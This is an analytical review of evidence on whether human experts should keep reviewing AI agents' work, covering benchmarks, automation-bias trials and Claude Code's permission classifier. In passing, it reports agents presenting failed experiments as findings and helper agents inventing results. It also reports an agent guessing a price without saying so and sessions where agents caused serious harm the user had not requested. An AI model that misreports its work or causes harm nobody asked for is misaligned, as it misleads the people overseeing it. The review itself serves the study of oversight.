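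Scientists worry about judgement as well as responsibility. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, argues that science is a vocation grounded in argument, curiosity and care, so scientists can't hand its judgements to machines. He acknowledges that submissions have surged while the number of qualified reviewers has not. Mind Matters (2025) reports that the biologist Carl Bergstrom objects even to a compromise in which the reviewer takes superficial notes and a language model writes them up. The Scholarly Kitchen's *May the AI Be with Science* (2025) adds that a handful of models dominate the field. If they made the subjective decisions, their biases could influence which research gets published, and therefore the direction of science. Human reviewers are biased too, but thousands of them are unlikely to share exactly the same biases.

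In medicine, the Utah licensing board made a similar point when it described a renewal as a chance to reconsider the treatment. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* makes the case for expert review in radiology, where experts put findings in context, weigh uncertainty and decide what matters for the patient. According to the article, AI will very probably become able to read scans alone, but technical performance by itself doesn't settle when to allow it.

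All sides agree that review is dangerous when reviewers approve work without really checking it. GitLab calls a checkpoint that nobody really uses "worse than none," and Monperrus would abolish it. People who want to keep expert review would give reviewers more time and less to read so that they can check the work properly. Newman and colleagues found some support for this in a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. The developers rated giving review proper support and making authors check more before they submit among the most helpful strategies. Developers who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't. This is consistent with Monperrus's view that adding AI to a process that still depends on human reviewers is a dead end.

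If an expert must read everything, agents can release only as much work as experts have time to read, and a competitor that drops the requirement will move faster. Supporters of this view don't always mention these drawbacks, and some of them, such as radiologists and programmers, are also defending their own jobs.

### How practitioners' arguments divide

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tried to map this dispute among programmers. They collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered out the irrelevant ones with a language model and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. Three AI agents labelled the claims in each document and attached a verbatim quotation to each label. One read neutrally, one looked for ways AI might erode review, and one looked for ways AI might strengthen it. The researchers then built a causal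 model from the labels, largely by hand, because their attempt to automate that step produced 15,029 shallow, overlapping statements.

The model has 26 factors and 67 links between them. Most paths run through the reviewer's skill and "review depth", the attention a reviewer gives to a change. Reviewers skim when there is more code to review. Polished code makes them even less careful, although reviewers who distrust AI read more closely. If nobody recorded why the agent wrote the code as it did, even a careful reviewer works more slowly and catches less. Skimming also leaves reviewers with a poorer understanding of the codebase, which makes their next review worse.

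The researchers gave 64 of the links a definite direction and marked three as contested. Two of the contested links are the effects of automated review on code quality and on code security. The third is the effect of a review policy, which speeds changes up if it covers only the risky ones and slows them down if it covers everything. This suggests that programmers disagree less about the harm of hurried reading than about what AI reviewers can do instead. It also explains how two programmers can honestly report opposite experiences. On one team, AI removes trivial faults and a colleague uses the time saved to read more deeply, while on another, the colleague sees that AI has approved the change and skims it.

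This is a map of arguments, which the researchers offer as a theory to test. Hundreds of people posting a claim doesn't make it true. The sample overrepresents early adopters and includes companies promoting their products, and AI may have written some of the documents. Other researchers could also have drawn the links differently.

Agarwal and colleagues turned to opinions because their data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not settle the matter. The share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes. It is unclear whether this was a return to independent review, because for about 40 percent of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review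 than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. The Claude Code team's goal of review by one human, possibly the author, raises the same problem.

### Six questions that decide between them

Each view depends on factual claims that someone could at least partly check. The table lists what would have to be true for each view to be right.

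| Question | To end routine review | To review only what is risky | To keep expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can agents finish expert work to an expert's standard? | Yes, for most routine work | Yes, for kinds of work that people can identify and measure | Not dependably, or only for the parts that a specification covers |
| How many errors do human reviewers catch, and do AI reviewers miss the same errors as AI authors? | People catch few, and AI reviewers catch most of what AI authors get wrong | People catch many when they have time, and AI reviewers can handle the easier errors | People catch serious errors that AI reviewers miss |
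| Can anyone pick out in advance the cases that need an expert? | Well enough to find the few exceptions | Yes, reliably | No, because dangerous cases often look routine |
| What happened to quality where organisations shortened review? | It held up or improved | It held up where experts still read the risky cases | It fell, or the harm was of a kind that takes time to appear |
| What happens to skill and shared knowledge when experts stop reviewing? | Mentoring and written explanations replace what review taught | The remaining cases keep experts in practice | Experts lose skills that they can't maintain in other ways |
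| Who answers for an error no expert looked at? | The organisation that set the rules, with a named person only where the law requires one | A named person who oversees the pipeline | Nobody can properly answer for work that nobody has read |

Each view depends more on some of these questions than on others. Monperrus's view depends most on the second, because if AI reviewers miss AI authors' mistakes, no human reads routine changes to catch them. Osmani, GitLab and the Claude Code team depend most on the third, because careful reading of the changes marked risky won't catch a dangerous one that was marked safe. Someone who wants to keep expert review could accept that agents' work is excellent and still defend review for the sake of skill and responsibility. But if human reviewers catch very few errors, those two benefits alone would have to justify the time experts spend reading everything.

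## Whether agents can finish expert work to an expert's standard

All three views depend partly on how good agents' finished work is, because a reviewer has less to catch when agents make fewer errors. Three tests published between October 2025 and January 2026 measure this on pieces of professional work instead of exam questions. The best agents scored 47.6 percent on one of them at launch, 24 percent on another and 2.5 percent on the third.

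### Office tasks, freelance projects and client files

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accounting. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI model's version with the human one, without knowing which was which. The best-performing model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human version 47.6 percent of the time. The models are now more than a year old, so current agents can probably do at least this well. The standard is fairly loose, since two graders agreed only 71 percent of the time.

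Work that loses such a comparison may still be usable. Other experts rated a set of losing entries by OpenAI's GPT-5 and called about 3 percent catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about 26 percent bad but not dangerous. They thought 23 percent were better than the competing version after all, and most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 lost roughly six in ten comparisons, so if these ratings are typical, about 18 percent of all its work was unfit for use, including about 2 percent that was catastrophic.

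*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on longer and messier jobs. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include animation, architecture, game development and data analysis, and half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours. Agents receive the same brief and files. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work, and whether it is at least as good as the professional's.

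At launch, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Some videos were far too short, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put the score at 16.1 percent. Either way, the top score rose about sixfold in nine months, partly because the newer models ran with better supporting software, but about five in six projects still failed.

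The evaluators weren't the real clients, and they spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement. That is long enough to notice a corrupted file, but perhaps not a wrong measurement in an engineering drawing. As agents stop making obvious mistakes, evaluators who judge this quickly could start to overstate the agents' progress.

Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert workers, built the third test, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each, leaving an average of 166 files per project. An agent has to find what it needs in those files and carry out a request that would take a professional one to two hours. It usually replies with a short written answer, such as a company's price-earnings ratio.

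In this test, experts list what a correct answer must contain, about four criteria per task, and an AI judge rather than an expert checks the agents' answers against the list. In a sample, the judge matched experts' verdicts 98.5 percent of the time. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best at launch, with 24.0 percent. Task writers could try their tasks on leading agents and make them harder, so agents might score higher on a random selection of similar work. Results also depend on the set-up. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran its own version of the test and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with Mercor's public leaderboard, which uses maximum reasoning effort and newer software.

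### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Work | Judges | What counts as a pass | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 self-contained office tasks | Professionals in the same occupation | As good as a professional's version, or better | 47.6% (October 2025) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | An AI judge using experts' criteria | Meets every criterion | 24.0% (January 2026) |
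| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Evaluators acting as the client | Acceptable to a client and as good as the professional's version | 2.5% (October 2025), about 16% (July 2026) |

The scores differ partly because GDPval's requests give the model all the context it needs. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42 percent of their usual length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. Models also did best on tasks of under two hours. Freelance projects are longer and often require an agent to check how something looks, sounds or moves, which current agents do badly.

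The tests also judge work by different standards. A GDPval grader chooses between two documents and might prefer a well-organised report despite a small mistake. But a client who needs a working floor plan can't use one with a missing wall, however good the rest is. APEX-Agents similarly gives credit only for attempts that meet every criterion. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5 percent of the criteria on an average task, but it met all of them in only 24 percent of attempts.

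None of these scores can be used directly as the error rate in the sum for escaped errors. The version a grader preferred may still contain an error, and a client may reject a web game for its amateurish graphics even if it works perfectly. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed all three tests and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could automate a whole profession. GDPval leaves out work that involves talking to other people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require dealing with the client.

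Managers are tempted to cut review because checking and redoing a model's work can use up most of the time the model saves. By OpenAI's figures, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do a GDPval task, and GPT-5 was 90 times faster, but an expert needed 109 minutes to assess the result. If the expert checks everything and redoes whatever isn't good enough, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do the work alone. Even if GPT-5's work were always good enough, the process would be only about three and a half times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes. OpenAI's calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which review is supposed to prevent.

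### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check much of their work automatically. On SWE-bench, which Monperrus cites in his case for ending routine review, a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had people review such solutions for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project, examined 296 changes by five AI models to three open-source projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

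The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR adjusted the AI models' scores to allow for this strictness. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They objected to some for poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the original problem.

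The agents were at a disadvantage in one respect, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but correct solution. METR's maintainers found this in only one of the 27 problems they checked for it.

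A high SWE-bench score therefore doesn't show that a team could merge most of an agent's work without reading it. But how much a human reviewer would add depends on why the maintainers rejected the changes. A style checker could handle some of their objections, but noticing that a change solves the wrong problem requires someone who understands the request.

### Six days on an open research question

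Every test so far has a finished human version or a list of correct answers to compare against. Researchers start with neither, and have to decide what evidence would answer their question and when to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this by giving an agent the central question of an unpublished paper. The researchers who wrote that paper had spent months on the question, and they graded the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up their answer because it wasn't online.

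The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt. The other presented a detector that warns when the data in a table is no longer the kind a model was built to handle. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and several AI tools to review its drafts.

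The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier research, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The research team stepped in only to patch a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable drafts. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early ones, but they clearly rejected both papers, scoring one at 2 out of 6 and the other at 1 out of 6.

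The agents' problems began when their first ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. After testing a few unsuccessful signals, one agent concluded that no such signal could work, which Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called "a huge leap." Neither agent started again, although each had more than half its model budget left. They also gradually lost track of explicit instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

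The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more useful. This is a problem for pipelines in which one agent sends work back to another until it passes, because the second agent may not be able to fix the problems the first one finds. Both papers were weak, so the experiment can't show how well the AI reviewers could tell strong papers from weak ones.

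Two papers make a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw much the same failures, though that agent used up its budget in just over two days. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic limits that model's ability to do this kind of research. A similar agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app by itself. Agents may therefore be much closer to expert standard on jobs with a clear endpoint than on jobs where part of the work is deciding what counts as an answer.

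### Ability and reliability

METR often describes an AI model's ability by its time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On the SWE-bench problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but about eight minutes when it meant maintainers' approval. METR warns that both estimates are rough because most of the problems are of similar length, but it is confident that horizons are much longer when based on tests than on maintainers' judgments.

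A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for work that nobody will check. METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, an agent with a 50-minute horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 30 seconds. The real curve could be steeper or flatter, but the tasks agents complete half the time are always much longer than the ones they complete reliably.

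The average also doesn't show how an agent's failures are spread across jobs. An agent that succeeds half the time might always succeed at the same half of its jobs, so a manager could give it those and send the rest to experts. But if it had an even chance of failing at every job, someone would have to check all its work.

Mercor ran each APEX-Agents task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded every time on 13 percent of the tasks, never on 63 percent, and in some runs but not others on 23 percent. If every task had carried the same 24 percent chance of success, it would have succeeded at least once on 89 percent of them, but it did so on only about 37 percent. Most of its failures came from tasks it failed in all eight runs. That is encouraging for deciding which tasks to give an agent, if someone can identify in advance the ones it can do.

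Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation at Princeton University for 15 AI models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times over. If *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, their consistency score for it is

consistency = (2*p* − 1)².

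The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so the score is only useful alongside the success rate.

The Princeton team found that consistency was still low and that overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well agents predict whether they will succeed, had improved only slightly in 24 months. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely on the research tasks. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also change the result. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The team tested only two sets of tasks, neither of which is expert work in the sense that medicine or law is. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that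 an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.

### How errors build up over a long job

Reliability matters more in an expert workflow than in a single task, because a mistake at any step can spoil the result. If a job has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then

chance that the whole job succeeds = *pⁿ*.

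An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error only 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). If a check after each step finds and repairs four-fifths of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance of finishing without an error rises to 82 percent (0.99²⁰). To reach 95 percent, the agent and its checks together could let through only about one error in 390 steps.

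Real steps are rarely independent, which can make the true figure higher or lower. Errors often cluster. An agent that misreads a request may get a dozen steps wrong in that job and make no mistakes in others. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in the same 5 percent of jobs, and the other 95 percent finish correctly even though the error rate per step is the same. Agents can also repair earlier mistakes. In the NeurIPS experiment, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge caught all five before the final draft.

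The figure could also be lower than 36 percent. An agent that gets a step right 95 percent of the time when it starts with clean information may do worse at step 15, when it has a long history to track and has begun to forget its instructions. Checks can be less independent than they look. If two checks each catch four-fifths of the errors, together they would miss 4 percent if their misses were independent, but 20 percent if they always missed the same ones.

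The formula also gives every step equal weight. In the NeurIPS experiment, hundreds of engineering steps went well, but the papers failed because of a few early decisions about data and method. An expert with little time might therefore help more by reviewing those decisions than by reading the finished paper.

### What would settle the question

A better test would follow real work after delivery. Researchers could assign ordinary jobs at random to agents or professionals, allow both the usual rounds of revision, and let clients decide whether to accept the results without knowing who did the work. They would then spend some months recording every error found and how much harm it did. Existing tests have parts of this design. GDPval has blind comparison and a rating of severity, and METR used the people who would decide whether to merge a change. But the work was never put to use in either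 test, so nobody could see what errors would have emerged later.

Such a trial would have to be large, because the most serious errors are rare. If professionals made a dangerous mistake in one job per thousand and agents in two, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take more than 20,000 jobs in each group. A large software company handles that many code changes fairly quickly, but few law firms or clinics could supply so many comparable cases.

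Client acceptance is also weaker evidence of quality outside software. Patients usually can't tell whether a prescription was the right one, and a company may not discover a badly drafted contract clause until a dispute years later. A medical trial would need to track patients' health, and for safety a physician would probably have to approve each decision first, as in Utah's pilot. The researchers could still record the agent's recommendations before the physician saw them, and have independent doctors judge how much harm each rejected one would have done.

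## How many errors human reviewers catch

An expert at the end of an agent pipeline protects the public only by catching the agents' errors. Fagan estimated that his inspection teams found 82 percent of the errors in one insurance program, but they spent hours reading a colleague's work aloud. People who check an agent's work often have a few minutes to review a long record of what the agent did. In recent experiments, their catch rates have ranged from less than one in seven to about two-thirds.

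### Checking a computer-using agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. It keeps a trace, a step-by-step record of its actions with reasons, summaries and screenshots.

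In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it along the way. Eight of the nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping basket succeeded. But the agent failed in five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Its most common fault in the aquarium task was to estimate the price of a child's ticket when it couldn't find one, which was easy to overlook. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

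In the second study, participants only judged whether finished answers were right. They could still read the full trace, along with one of three summaries that the researchers had made by hand. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text that linked each claim to a screenshot. The third was a specification that listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum membership didn't want guest passes.

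Participants spotted 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each summary was tested on a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little besides the process.

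In the third study, the team compared the ordinary display with a new one that built the specification into the trace. Twelve new participants used each display to judge four answers, two of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The paper reports that overall accuracy rose from 73 percent with the ordinary display to 77 percent with the new one. The counts in the first two rows below are inferred from the paper's averages.

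| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected by mistake | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With the new display, people found the same number of errors somewhat faster, but they were more confident when they were wrong. There were so few participants that the time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence only just passes the usual statistical threshold. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green ticks contributed to the false confidence. A tick appeared next to any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if it hadn't been.

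Reviewing in the study was in some ways easier than ordinary review. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants had plenty to find, and many of them redid the task in the browser. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life. But they were unfamiliar with the tasks, and a professional checking work in their own field might notice more.

### Experts who see a wrong answer first

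Professionals have a different problem, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for assessing breast scans. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

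When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 percent of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the very experienced ones got 45.5 percent right, the moderately experienced 24.8 percent and the inexperienced 19.8 percent. The drop reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that these figures don't transfer directly to practice, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. That system got 30 percent of its grades wrong, and few hospitals would keep a real one with that error rate.

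*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience offered more protection against AI errors. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, in 20 scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of those scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. Each group gave only 30 such ratings per round. The AI's false alarms may also be easier for experts to catch than aneurysms it missed, because a false alarm shows them where to look.

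Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when it comes from a chatbot they can choose whether to consult. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Doctors who could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for their reasoning, while those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent.

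After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This is an average over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, it was about 28 points on those. The errors evidently still affected doctors who had been trained, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, says long shifts and falling vigilance could make doctors more accepting of AI advice, but a 75-minute session doesn't reproduce either.

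Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested whether they could tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's help. They did barely better than chance, so the doctors don't seem to have simply copied its assessments. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors, and a doctor can write notes in their own words and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

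Automation bias also makes the results from Utah harder to interpret. Physicians there agreed with 91 percent of Doctronic's recommended renewals, but they were reviewing recommendations the system had already made. Agreement could be high because the system is accurate or because physicians defer to it.

### When a person improves on the AI

A reviewer can miss a mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) accounts for both by combining 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

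The differences below are given as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

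One team tested people and an AI on two tasks. People identified 81 percent of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. In the hotel task, letting people make the final decision raised the error rate from 27 percent for the AI alone to 31 percent. The calculation of escaped errors leaves out this kind of harm because it includes only the errors that reviewers fail to remove, not those they add.

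Combinations also did worse at choosing between fixed options than at creating content such as text or images. Approving or rejecting work is a choice of that kind. However, most of these experiments used short tasks with older AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the average loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same pattern has since appeared in studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis is therefore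 itself an example of automated expert work with reduced human review, and the researchers say it needs larger independent audits.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 participants, all practising doctors, access to a language model and the rest only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The cases were written summaries, so someone had already examined the patient and decided what to write down.

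### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic has published a much larger comparison between people and an automated check. Its Claude Code agent can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. In "auto mode", which became the default for most subscribers in August 2026, a classifier (an AI model that sorts commands into acceptable and dangerous ones) decides instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in an experiment, while the classifier caught 89 percent.

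The human baseline of 13.6 percent comes from a coding study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and only 143 testers refused it. The 13.6 percent isn't a catch rate for expert review, because the testers were approving individual steps in the middle of other work and never examined a finished product.

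Developers may be more careful when a command could delete their own files, but Anthropic's data on real users doesn't settle this. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many click without reading, but most of those commands are presumably safe to approve. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude shows them before starting work, which suggests that they read the plans, though they may reject them because they want something different and not because they have found a mistake.

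Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic benefits when its agent can run for hours without interruption, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

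### Why errors get past a reviewer

Search experiments have long shown that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, because they expect to find nothing and stop looking sooner. Someone reviewing an agent that rarely makes mistakes is also looking for something rare, and the results above are consistent with this effect.

| Experiment | How common the errors were | Share that reviewers got right |
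|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 suggestions | 20–46%, depending on experience |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 14% |

The people and tasks differ so much that rarity may explain little of this decline. A proper test would keep the task the same and change only the number of errors. Experiments also tend to include far more errors than a reviewer would meet at work, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, treat this as a possible source of bias. Their radiologists read a set of scans with one cancer for every healthy case, a far higher share than in routine screening. If rarity matters as much in review as in search experiments, many published catch rates are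 too high.

Fewer errors can escape review even when the catch rate falls. In the earlier example of a department without agents, reviewers caught 35 errors per 1,000 items and missed 15. With an agent that makes ten errors per 1,000 items, fewer would escape even if reviewers caught none of them. But at a catch rate of 30 percent, reviewers would read 1,000 items to find three errors, when they used to find 35.

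Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. A person who rushes a report tends to leave typos, gaps and clumsy sentences, so the reader knows to slow down, but a language model can write a false paragraph as smoothly as a true one. In the Magentic-UI studies, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket contained two. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. Similarly, a lawyer could look up every case cited in an AI-drafted brief and not notice that it leaves out an argument.

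This evidence is indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent wording increases automation bias but found no study that tested it. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers the same errors in polished and in clumsy wording.

Reviewers also have less time for each item when agents produce more. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results didn't change with session length. Tiredness, habit and a growing expectation that prompts are safe could all have contributed to the testers' decline. Testers who saw that many prompts may also have been clicking faster from the start.

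The Magentic-UI figures give a rough idea of how having less time would affect reviewers. Participants who caught an error with the ordinary display took about four and a half minutes on average, a pace of about 13 answers an hour. If agents tripled the number of answers and nobody hired more reviewers, each answer would get 90 seconds. Probably very few participants caught an error that quickly, since their times clustered closely around the average.

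### Designing a better check

People who want to keep expert review can argue that these experiments mostly tested review under bad conditions, all of which a company could change. The reviewers saw the AI's answer first, seldom learned whether they had been right and, in Anthropic's case, clicked through one harmless prompt after another.

The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 72 doctors trained to use AI worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a score and a traffic light that rated its advice on each case. Those doctors scored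 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings came from three other language models, so the remedy depends on those models detecting ChatGPT's errors. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

Another remedy is to have experts form their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents made their own assessment, then saw the AI's output and could revise what they had decided. When they changed a grade, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. Judging first therefore doesn't remove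 deference to the AI, and the residents' explanations can't show how much it reduces that deference.

Having an expert do the task in order to judge the AI's answer also uses up most of the time that AI saves. An average GDPval task would take the professional 404 minutes, compared with 109 minutes to assess a finished answer. This method makes more sense for a scan that takes a minute to read, or for a small sample of longer work.

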